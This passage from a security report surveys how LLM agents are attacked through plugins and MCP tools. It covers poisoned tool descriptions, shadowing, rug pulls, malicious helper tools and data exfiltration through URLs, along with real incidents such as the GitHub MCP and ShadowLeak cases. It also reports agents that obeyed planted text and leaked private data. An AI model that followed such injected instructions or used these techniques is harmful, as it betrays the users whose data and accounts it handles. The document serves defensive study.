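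Some tools also have real authority. A company might require its agent to consult a permission checker before acting on a request, and to obey the answer. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from a document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision. Both reach the model as tool output, but the developer gave authority only to the permission checker.

Tools are also often right about facts. A calculation is usually more reliable than the user's guess, and a current web page may be more reliable than what the model learned in training. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found cases where the instruction hierarchy inverted. The researchers speculate that models learn to trust tools because tools are correct in most of their training examples. It is sensible to believe a tool about tomorrow's weather, but a model may not reliably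 distinguish believing a tool's facts from obeying its instructions.

The ranking also puts tools below users without separating one tool from another, which matters more for plugins than for attacks in general. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), existing methods assign trust by a few role labels that developers fix when they train the model. A bank's reply and a stranger's product review therefore have the same rank. A developer can describe the difference in the prompt, but the model has to interpret that description like any other text.

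If a model followed the ranking perfectly, the lamp attack would fail, because the model would not obey instructions in the seller's paragraph. The seller's text could still mislead the model, though. If a listing gives a false price or delivery date, the model may pass it on to the payment tool or the calendar while treating the listing purely as information, as it was trained to do. A context boundary would have to deal with every kind of influence, not only the commands that the instruction hierarchy covers.

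### Text that gains a more trusted role

This assumes the harness gives each piece of text the right role. Li and colleagues examined 12 widely used harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, and found that text from a low-trust source can end up with a more trusted role.

A harness builds the context from the conversation and many other sources, such as configuration files, descriptions of installed components, and memory files that carry notes between sessions. Each source has a role, and a scope that determines whether its text lasts for one session, applies to one project, or applies to all of the user's projects. If an agent saves text from a web page in a memory file, the harness may load that file in the next session as though the user or the developer had written it, which gives the model more reason to obey the text.

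To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues used an AI-based tool to list the context sources in each harness's code. They then ran the harness with random marker strings in those sources and recorded the role under which each marker reached the model. Of the 282 sources they confirmed across the 12 harnesses, 183 (65%) entered under the system role, the most trusted, and only 30 entered under the tool role. The role for the same kind of file also varied by vendor. Project instruction files enter as user messages in Codex and Claude Code but as system messages in Cline, Kimi CLI and several others.

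Pairing each source with every source of higher rank or wider scope gave 1,761 possible routes. The researchers tested each in two runs. In the first, they placed a harmless instruction in the lower source and checked whether the agent copied it to the higher one. For the second, they deleted the original and restarted the agent on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the model from the higher source on 74% of the routes, and the agent carried it out on 58%.

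The 58% is a share of routes, not the chance that an attack on a real user succeeds, and it assumes the attacker already controls the lower source. The researchers consider their count of working routes a minimum because their tool used simple, automatically generated instructions. However, these harnesses let the agent write files, and an assistant that can't would offer fewer places to store hostile text.

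The second run is worrying for plugins because the agent still followed the copy after the original text was gone. A user who removed a suspicious plugin might therefore leave its instructions in a memory file, under a more trusted role than the plugin had.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions that reduce the problem. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a "context manifest", a list of everything the harness loads into the context, with the role and scope of each source. This would give users and security teams information that they mostly can't see now without reading the source code, though it wouldn't block any attack.

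### The same mistake in web browsers

Browsers once had a similar problem. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one website cannot read another site's pages or stored data. Chrome also ran web pages in sandboxed processes, which kept a hostile page away from the user's files and devices. But according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, pages from different sites often shared a process until version 67, and Chrome relied on that process to keep them apart. An attacker who took over the process could bypass the policy and read data from the other sites in it. Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) concluded in *Site Isolation* that sharing processes was no longer safe, partly because people kept so much private data on websites.

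From version 67, Chrome on desktop computers put each site in its own process. The main browser process, where hostile pages don't run, now controls which cookies, saved passwords and permissions each site's process can use. Pages from different sites can still send each other messages through a function called postMessage. Iqbal and colleagues had this arrangement in mind for plugins.

An agent with sandboxed plugins resembles Chrome before version 67. In both, the sandbox protects the computer, but the component that keeps plugins or websites apart can be influenced by any of them. Chrome's developers fixed this by putting different sites in separate processes. Doing so without breaking existing websites took years, and the separate processes use more memory, but the developers didn't have to change what a web page was.

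However, Chromium lists cross-site request forgery among the attacks that it does not expect site isolation to prevent. A forged request arrives with a valid login, so keeping the pages in separate processes makes no difference. Rehberger named the plugin attack after this one, and the comparison suggests that isolation alone may not be enough for plugins either. Websites can defend themselves by checking which page a request came from, because browsers can report it, but a plugin's server has no equivalent information to check.

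### Android's confused deputies

Android separates apps more strictly than older desktop systems did, by running apps from different developers as different system users. An app without permission to use a function can still send a request to an app that has that permission. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Permission Re-Delegation*, studied cases in which the more privileged app carried out the request, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

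Their defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged app. Felt and colleagues reason that the receiving app is now acting under the sender's influence, so it should have no more power than the sender. They built versions for Android and for a browser, and the Android version stopped the attacks they had found in the system's own apps.

The same rule would stop the lamp attack. Once the model had read the seller's listing, the agent would lose access to the order history and mailbox, because the seller has no right to either. But the rule would also stop the user from buying a friend a mouse and emailing the invoice, since that task also starts with a product search. A phone app only sometimes receives messages from less privileged apps, but an agent reads strangers' text in almost every task, so it would have hardly any permissions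 most of the time.

Android's protection has not been complete either. In 2022, more than a decade after Felt and colleagues' work, *FReD* identified 12 confused deputies in the system services of three Android 10 devices. Third-party apps could use them to reach files they had no permission to open. These services had defined interfaces, and Android's developers had known about the problem for years.

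### What natural language changes

As in browsers and phones, the component that enforces a boundary in an agent should be one that the parties it separates can't influence, and information should cross the boundary only through channels that someone has deliberately set up. A harness can meet both requirements because it is ordinary software that doesn't interpret the text it passes along.

Plugins differ from Android apps in their interfaces. When one Android app sends another a message, the system can identify the sender, and the receiving app's developer has decided in advance what each kind of message can do. If the developer makes a mistake, someone can find it by reviewing the code. Iqbal and colleagues contrast this with plugins, whose functions are described in ordinary language that a model may interpret too broadly or too narrowly. No developer could list every sentence that can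 make a model send an email.

A defined channel can restore some of that precision for simple data. If the flight plugin can pass the calendar only a date and a time, it can't pass an instruction. Alice's email about the light bulb doesn't fit into fields like these. The agent has to read it as language to know what to buy, so everything else in the email reaches the model too.

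## By which routes can one plugin reach another?

The model reads three kinds of text from an MCP server: tool descriptions while it plans, descriptions of a tool's input fields while it fills in a call, and results once the tool has run. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) found that popular software for building agents passes all three to the model unchecked. A malicious plugin maker controls all three and can rewrite them after the user has approved the plugin, whereas an outsider such as the lamp seller normally controls only part of a result.

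### Text in tool results

The lamp attack arrives in a tool result. The attacker only needs to put text where a benign plugin will read it, such as in a product listing or an inbox.

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a test in which the company connected a WhatsApp plugin to Cursor, a coding agent, and planted instructions in a WhatsApp message to the user. When the agent listed the user's chats, the plugin returned this message too, and the agent then sent the user's contacts in a message to the attacker's number. The same plugin brought in the instructions and sent out the data, but the instructions could also have told the agent to use another plugin's tool.

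Attacking through a message in a tool's output was harder than attacking through a tool description. Wording that had worked in a description failed in a message until the researchers disguised it as part of the surrounding data. They suggest, without having tested either explanation, that training may teach models to give tool output less authority than tool descriptions, and that output stands out less in the context.

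A user might notice the strange message in their chat list. The agent would show an ordinary answer and, if the app asks for approval, a request to run the next tool.

### Descriptions of tools the agent never calls

AMZPRO's description changed the language of ChatGPT's replies without ChatGPT calling the plugin. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed that a description can also change how an agent uses another plugin's permissions.

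The researchers first gave Cursor a malicious tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read two private files and pass their contents in an extra input field. One file held credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other was an SSH key, which gives access to other computers. Cursor followed the instructions. The user had to approve the call, but the approval dialog shortened the inputs so that the key was not visible. An attacker with the MCP credentials could use the other plugins without going through the model again.

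In the second test, Cursor had a trusted email plugin as well as the malicious arithmetic plugin. This time the arithmetic tool's description contained a false technical rule about how to address emails. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker. This is an example of tool shadowing, in which the user has to install the malicious plugin but doesn't have to use it. The user would see a call to the trusted email tool, and only the recipient field would show that anything was wrong.

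Revoking a malicious server's tools does not stop shadowing, because the data leaks through a trusted server. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this in a formal model by comparing two runs that differ only in the user's secret. The secret has leaked if the attacker receives different data in the two runs and would have received nothing from an agent free of the hostile text. In the shadowing case, the secret is the content of an email and the trusted server is the mail server.

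The same paper describes an effective restriction, which blocks every tool except the one that sends mail to the user's chosen recipient. It has to apply from the start of the session, because the model processes tool descriptions before anything else. An agent restricted this way could do little besides send that one email.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the largest recent test of these attacks, in July 2026. They combined 18 models with 12 ways of building an agent, which were 11 software frameworks and a direct connection to the model. Each agent had access to a malicious server and a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests. The researchers gave each agent a harmless task and tried 45 attacks, most aimed at a secret the researchers had planted in a file.

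The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. An attack counted as successful once the agent made a call that served it. A request reached the researchers' collection server in only 742 runs, partly because about half of the successful attacks used a dummy tool that recorded the call without sending anything. In 255 of those 742 runs, the request carried the secret.

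The 742 runs, about 8% of all runs, are the clearest evidence about cross-plugin attacks. Only the honest server's tools could reach the collection server, so in each of these runs the malicious server's text had led the agent to use another server's tool.

The choice of model affected attack success far more than the choice of framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 framework configurations fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. No framework checked tool descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. This happened to block 14 attacks in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name.

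Plain instructions in a description worked in 27.2% of runs. The one scenario that Shaikh and Montaruli classed as shadowing worked in 13.9%, and a scenario that disguised its text with Unicode encoding never worked. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it made the harmful call after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

All the attacks build on published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar ones. Each test also used a single user request, so the tests don't cover attacks that develop over a long conversation.

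### Descriptions that change after approval

A user who reads a plugin's descriptions before installing it approves only the text that the server sends at that moment. Invariant Labs exploited this in another WhatsApp test. The malicious plugin offered a random fact of the day and at first had a harmless description. The second time the plugin started, its server sent a new description with instructions for the agent on how to use the WhatsApp plugin. The next message the agent sent for the user went to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached.

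Cursor asked the user to approve that message, but the dialog showed only an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The user would have had to scroll right to see the chat history. The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and Cursor did not ask the user to approve the tool's new description. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop the attack, because the agent could already read the messages.

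Security researchers call such a change a rug pull. Besides new descriptions, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists changes to the code behind an unchanged description, a switch to a different server, and a series of edits too small to raise suspicion. An attacker can carry out a rug pull without the plugin maker's cooperation by compromising a software package the plugin depends on.

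Honest plugins change all the time too. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed in some way. The headline on Antipov's July 2026 news report presented this as a third of connectors changing their permissions, which is wrong. The 37% covers every kind of change that PromptArmor recorded:

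| Change to existing connectors | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began giving the model general instructions | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to create, edit or delete | 21 |

The last row is the closest to what the headline described, and it covers less than 1% of the connectors. Even a request for a new scope does not widen a permission until the user approves it. But a new tool can add capabilities without new approval if the existing scopes already allow them. Dropbox's connector, for instance, grew from eight tools to 24 in the six weeks, and the number of its tools that could write rose from three to ten.

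A connector can also influence the agent through its general instructions. ChatGPT recently added a field for these, and the text goes straight into the model's context. PromptArmor gives the example of Aleph, whose connector asks the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gives poor results. That feedback could include any sensitive data the user was working on, even though the request looks like ordinary quality control.

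PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it has an incentive to make changes to them sound alarming. The changes it describes look like ordinary product development by companies such as Slack, Google and Dropbox. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found similar turnover among MCP servers, where later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

The standard defence is pinning. The agent's software stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description, and refuses the tool or asks the user to approve it again if the hash changes. In PromptArmor's figures, new tools, rewritten descriptions and changed inputs add up to 3,477 changes, so a user with ten average connectors would face about 14 in six weeks. That many prompts would be manageable, although few users could judge whether a rewritten description is safe.

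A store could do this checking for its users. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of server descriptions changed within 30 days. These are short summaries, not the tool descriptions that the model reads, but the result is still relevant to planning reviews. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught only about 20% of later changes among known servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

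Pinning cannot detect a server that keeps its description but changes its behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools on public servers whose responses had changed although the servers' recorded version numbers had not. The paper introduces a check that compares a tool's current responses with earlier ones. In a simulated rug pull, this check cut the share of calls that returned corrupted data from 6.3% to 1.7%. An attacker could still wait until the checks are over. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) argues that detectors designed for a single injected text miss servers that behave well for a while and then turn hostile.

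### Tools that claim another tool needs them

Some malicious tools contain no obviously hostile instruction. They offer a service that seems to help with another tool, and the agent includes them in its plan. "Les Dissonances" (Li, Liao, Jian Cui and Luyi Xing, NDSS security conference, February 2026) studies this kind of attack. It defines an agent's control flow as the order in which the agent runs its tools. A malicious tool hijacks the control flow when it gets the agent to run it just before or after a tool the user needs.

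One of the researchers' targets was a YouTube search tool that takes a comma-separated list as input. They wrote a second tool to prepare such lists, and the agent almost always called it first. This helper did prepare the lists, but it could also send the user's query to its developer or replace the search terms so that the results contained disinformation. Another helper converted company names into stock tickers for a financial news tool. GPT-4o-mini could supply the tickers itself, yet it called the helper whenever one was available.

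Many tools give an attacker this kind of opening because they need input in a particular format or outside knowledge, and they sometimes return errors that another tool could offer to explain. The attacker has to get the malicious helper tool installed alongside its target, for example in a bundle of useful tools. The user would see one extra step with a sensible name.

Li and Liao describe a successful malicious tool t with two conditions:

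exec(T, S) ≈ exec(T ∪ {t}, S)

Pr(T* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ Pr(T* | S) + ε, with ε > 0

T is the set of legitimate tools, S is the agent's context, and T* is the set of tools the agent would most likely choose without t. Under the first condition, the task looks much the same with or without t. Under the second, the agent is more likely to choose T* together with t than T* alone. The first condition makes these tools hard to catch, because defences usually look for text or behaviour that doesn't fit the task.

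Once the tool is part of the plan, it can harvest or pollute data. It harvests data by listing that data among its inputs. For example, a tool described as checking whether an address is plausible can include the user's current location as an input for comparison. It pollutes data by changing the target tool's input or output. In one demonstration, a tool described as validating stock data raised the prices by 10%. In another run, a polluting tool replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's while the agent was looking up Netflix's share price.

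### What the Chord scanner found

Li and Liao built a scanner, Chord, to find out how many existing tools a malicious helper could attach itself to. For each target tool, Chord uses a language model to write one helper that should run before the target and one that should run after it. It then tests each helper by giving an agent five different tasks. If the agent runs the helper in fewer than three, Chord can rewrite the helper's description and try again. Where hijacking works, Chord runs further rounds to test harvesting and polluting.

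The researchers collected 281 tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and tested the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or complicated preparation. The test agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Attack worked at least once | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Harvesting | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
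| Polluting | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

Li and Liao round the first two totals down to 75% and 72%. Their introduction gives the harvesting and polluting rates as shares of the hijacked tools, but their results table shows that both are shares of all 66 tools. As shares of the 50 hijacked tools, the rates would be 96% and 90%.

A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, in either position, so 75% is not the chance that a given attack succeeds. Among hijacked tools, the median success rate was 100% when the helper ran before the target. When the helper ran after it, the median was 60% for LangChain tools and 80% for LlamaIndex tools. Polluting was less reliable, and for half of the tools it affected, it worked in only one or two rounds.

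The word "vulnerable" is also a little misleading here, because the weakness is in how the agent chooses tools. The 66 tools had no bug that their developers could fix, and a YouTube search tool is not at fault for needing its input in a certain format. The 75% figure shows that a malicious helper could attach itself to most ordinary tools, but it doesn't measure how many such helpers exist.

Weaker models were harder to hijack. When the researchers reused the LangChain helpers with other models, the helpers that ran before the target succeeded in 75.2% of attempts with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. Scout's rate was low mainly because it often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid inputs.

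### Four defences that made little difference

Li and Liao then picked ten of the hijacked tools at random and repeated the attacks with four existing defences:

- AirGap uses a model to remove unnecessary data from the inputs to each call.
- A tool filter asks a model to keep only the tools that the user's request needs.
- Spotlighting puts markers around tool output and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them.
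- An injection detector classifies tool output as safe or hostile.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for helpers running before and after the target tool.

| Defence | Hijacking, before / after | Harvesting, before / after | Polluting, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 73% | 49% / 46% | 18% / 41% |
| AirGap | 66% / 74% | 55% / 44% | 11% / 47% |
| Tool filter | 67% / 57% | 51% / 61% | 13% / 43% |
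| Spotlighting | 60% / 79% | 59% / 40% | 19% / 35% |
| Injection detector | 77% / 76% | 50% / 61% | 20% / 29% |

No defence lowered all six rates, and several rates went up. The test was small, with ten tools and five attempts each, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The results do rule out a large, consistent benefit from any of the four defences on these tools.

Spotlighting and the detector look for instructions in tool output, but the malicious helpers return only the kind of data their descriptions specify. AirGap leaves this data in place because it appears relevant to the task. The filter was the most effective of the four at removing malicious helpers, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool too. Li and Liao could also get their helpers past the filter by rewording the descriptions.

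Two more ambitious designs, IsolateGPT and ACE, both selected malicious tools in a task that compares taxi fares. IsolateGPT runs each tool separately, but its planner still reads all the descriptions, and it put the malicious helper directly after the honest fare tool in all ten rounds. The system asks the user before one tool receives another's data, so a careful user could still refuse. ACE makes an abstract plan before it looks at the available tools or their descriptions. It then has to match each step to a real tool, and it always chose a malicious copy whose description was closer to the plan's wording. Each design was tested in a single demonstration, which shows that it can fail in this way but not how often.

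### Arguments that ask for too much

A tool sees only what the model passes to it, so a malicious developer benefits from making the model pass more. The attacker must control the tool's name and description and get the user to install it. *ContextLeak* (August 2026) tests this attack using a small language model trained to write names and descriptions that present the tool as a necessary first step and full context as essential for a good result. The descriptions contain no explicit instruction to leak anything.

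To measure a leak, they compared the arguments A that the tool received with the actual context C:

score = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Lev(A, C) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and |A| and |C| are the lengths of the texts. An exact copy scores 1.

The main test used 200 simulated users, each with a few legitimate tools, and an agent running on Qwen-3-8B. In 92% of cases, the agent chose tools designed to obtain the user's request, and then passed them the request almost word for word, with an average score of 0.99. For tools designed to obtain the conversation history, the figures were 89% and 0.85. The same tools also worked on models they were not written for. GPT-5.1 chose those targeting the request in 71% of cases and those targeting the history in 67%.

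A harder test used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a set of 20 tools. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, with an average score of 0.77 when it did. That selection rate is much lower than in the simulations, but still high for a tool the user did not need.

The user would see a call to a plausible tool with a long input. If the app shortens inputs in its approval dialog, as Cursor did in Invariant Labs' tests, the user would not see how long the input was.

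In these experiments the malicious tool was usually the only one the agent called, so there were no results from other tools for it to take. *ContextLeak* therefore shows that a tool can obtain the user's words and a list of their other tools, but leaves the theft of other tools' results to future work. Harvesting in "Les Dissonances" partly addresses such theft, and Croce and South's weather plugin received a bank balance in this way. A conversation history can also contain another plugin's data if the agent repeated it in an earlier answer.

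Four automated detectors, including one made for MCP, missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions. Two training methods against prompt injection cut the selection rate on a Llama model to 10% or less, but they also reduced its already poor ability to choose the right tool. Checking the arguments of each call is more promising, because the leaked data has to appear there. But legitimate tools need context as well, and a filter that is too strict would break them. A travel plugin, for example, can't book a trip without dates and a destination.

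### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

The evidence on whether newer models are more exposed is mixed. *ContextLeak* found that they are, and Li and Liao saw the same pattern with their helpers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises a similar result from MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real MCP servers. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, however, Anthropic's newest models resisted best, with rates below 2% compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3.

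One explanation is that the studies test different kinds of attack. Most of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks tell the agent to do something plainly unrelated to the task, such as sending a file of secrets to a web address, and developers can train models to refuse that. A helper that formats a search query gives the model nothing obvious to refuse, and a model that plans well has more reason to use it. No study has run both kinds of attack on the same current models, so this explanation is a guess.

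### Matching defences to routes

Scanning descriptions when the user installs a plugin takes little work. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that looked for encoded text, unusual length and wording that resembles instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions. Six of those nine merely contained instructions on when to use a related tool, which are normal in honest plugins but also appear in shadowing attacks. Another proposal, TRUSTDESC, which *Weighing the Envelope* also summarises, ignores the maker's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. That would remove hidden instructions, but it requires access to the code, and many plugins run on their makers' servers.

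It is also unclear who should apply these defences. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the agent's software should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. Microsoft, responding for AutoGen, and deepset, responding for Haystack, said developers should connect only to servers they trust. Deepset did agree, though, to make this clearer in its documentation.

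Those answers make sense for a developer who picks a few servers and reads their code. They work less well for someone who installs connectors from a directory and may never see the descriptions or learn when they change.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Defence that addresses it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Text that an honest plugin will fetch | Restrict which tools the agent can use after it reads outside text | Blocks legitimate requests that arrive by email or on a web page |
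| Poisoned description | An installed plugin | Scan descriptions, and show users the full description and full inputs | The scanner missed 25 of 45 attacks, and users may not read long inputs |
| Shadowing | An installed plugin, even if the agent never calls it | Control data flows between plugins | Cutting off only the malicious plugin has no effect |
| Change after approval | The plugin's server or its software packages | Pin descriptions and ask again when they change | Behaviour can change under the same description |
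| Claimed dependency | An installed plugin that seems to help another | Load only the tools that the task needs | Can remove honest tools, and attackers can reword descriptions to pass |
| Excessive arguments | The name, description and input fields of an installed tool | Check what data each call contains | Honest tools need context too |

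## What has happened in real products?

Researchers began demonstrating cross-plugin attacks on ChatGPT in May 2023, and have since found similar weaknesses in products from Microsoft, Anthropic, GitHub and others.

### WebPilot, Zapier and Chat with Code

In the first complete attack, Johann Rehberger combined two ChatGPT plugins from different makers. WebPilot read web pages. Zapier, a service that automates work in other apps, could read the user's email, Google Drive and Slack through OAuth access. When ChatGPT read Rehberger's page through WebPilot, text planted on the page led it to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier and summarise it. ChatGPT then added the summary to a web address and opened that address through WebPilot, sending the summary to the server there.

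WebPilot both brought in the malicious instructions and sent out the stolen data, as the weather plugin did in Croce and South's experiment, but WebPilot was not itself malicious. According to Embrace The Red, this was the first use of indirect prompt injection to steal personal data through a second plugin. Zapier quickly added a confirmation step, and Rehberger hoped OpenAI would build a general protection into ChatGPT.

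Rehberger then looked for other plugins with similar access. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth. Rehberger tried a few of the 51 and found more that were vulnerable. One was Chat with Code, which let ChatGPT work on the user's projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code. In the demonstration, text on a web page led ChatGPT to make all the user's private repositories public. This attack needed no separate way to send data out, because anyone can read a public repository.

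By then, OpenAI's rules called for rejecting plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Chat with Code was in the store anyway. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times and received little response.

A Reddit post described ChatGPT creating a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that the user had not asked for. The user had enabled two plugins, Chat with Code and Link Reader. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it did not require confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. The unwanted issue seems to have been an accident, and nobody established whether text from Link Reader had caused it.

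### A public issue and a private salary

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked GitHub's official MCP server. They connected it to Claude Desktop, using a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, so they posted one containing their instructions on the game's repository. They then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues.

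Claude read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied details from them into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) lists the leaked details, including the name of a private project, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow".

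GitHub's MCP server alone brought in the hostile text, read the private data and published it. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, had worried about people combining several MCP servers, but found that GitHub had put all three parts of the lethal trifecta in one. A reviewer could therefore have found the danger by examining this plugin alone, which was not possible with the shopping and email plugins.

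Invariant Labs argued that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted server would scan tool calls involving public repositories and block any that contained an exposed secret, such as an access token. GitHub acknowledged that leaks of other data would get through. A salary is private but not a secret in this sense, so the scanner would probably not have stopped the demonstration.

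### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's connectors again gave the model access to both private mail and the web, the combination Rehberger had exploited. Deep Research, a mode that spends up to half an hour gathering sources for a report, could read a user's Gmail and browse the web in the same task. *ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware in September 2025, disclosed an attack that exploited this combination.

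The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, it read this email along with a genuine one containing an employee's name and address. It then put the employee's details in a URL and opened it with its built-in browser. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user did not have to open the email or follow a link.

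The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it. Deep Research identified the first attempts at the attack as malicious, and later versions worked only some of the time. The final version succeeded in every repeated test, but Radware does not give the number of tests. Radware reported the problem on June 18. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on September 3.

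OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it could no longer add stolen data to them. ChatGPT could still open addresses exactly as it found them, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that this was enough to leak data. An attacker could supply a set of ready-made addresses and infer the data from which ones ChatGPT opened.

ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory, which keeps notes about the user between conversations. To separate memory from connectors, OpenAI had blocked memory in a chat once ChatGPT had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connector. If the user shared a hostile file, ChatGPT could save an instruction from it to memory. In later chats, that instruction could make ChatGPT read an email from the attacker before it answered the user. Another version collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker could send the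 same email to the user's contacts.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. The findings came out on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). In both of Radware's main attacks, the Gmail connector supplied the hostile text and the private data, and ChatGPT's own browser sent the data out. Radware expects the technique to work with other connectors, such as Google Drive, Teams and GitHub, but its demonstrations mainly used Gmail.

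Anthropic had a similar problem. Claude's web tool could not open addresses that Claude had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used a site full of such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory. Anthropic stopped the tool from following those links, but said it had already found the problem internally and did not pay Paul a reward.

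### From an error report to the command line

An attacker can do more with a coding agent because the agent can usually run commands on the developer's computer. In August 2025 Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that began with an email to a company's support desk. Many companies automatically turn such emails into tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, Cursor sometimes searched the company's code for an access token and sent it to an outside website. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers that access trusted content, which is hard for a support team because its job is to read messages from strangers.

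In June 2026, Tenet Security found a more direct version of the attack that used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Sentry gives each project a key for submitting reports, which it says developers can safely publish. An attacker could use the key to submit a fake report containing commands that looked like Sentry's own advice. If a developer then asked a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the commands with the developer's privileges.

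Tenet reported that the attack had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the attack could work against more than 100 real targets and found 2,388 organisations with usable keys exposed. Tenet did not find that criminals had attacked those organisations. The gain in privilege was unusually large because the attack turned permission to submit an error report into the ability to run code on a developer's machine.

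### An email to oneself

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send email to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. The agent could include images stored on an outside server, which the mail program requested when the user opened the message. The image addresses could contain private data, so requesting the images could send that data to the server.

In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Copilot Cowork that combined its access to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, with its ability to send mail, although Microsoft provided both. OneDrive can create download links that work without signing in. Hostile text could lead the agent to put such links in a message, which would let the attacker download the files. Willison does not mention a fix in his account.

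### Four findings in July

The four pieces of July 2026 research covered in The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) are quite different, although the article presents them as examples of the same flaw. Only one started with hostile text in a plugin's data. In that study, researchers sent emails containing an attacker's instructions to a test inbox connected to a personal agent. The emails got past the spam filter, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user.

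Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. This could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The other extension gained the use of Claude for Chrome's access through a programming error, not through text that the model had read. Anthropic could fix the error by checking that a person had really clicked.

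The flaw in Claude for Chrome was still unfixed in version 1.0.80, released on July 7, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*. The Next Web wrote that the flaw still worked after eight releases. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) agreed that the weakness was still in the code but reported that, according to Manifold itself, attackers could not currently exploit it.

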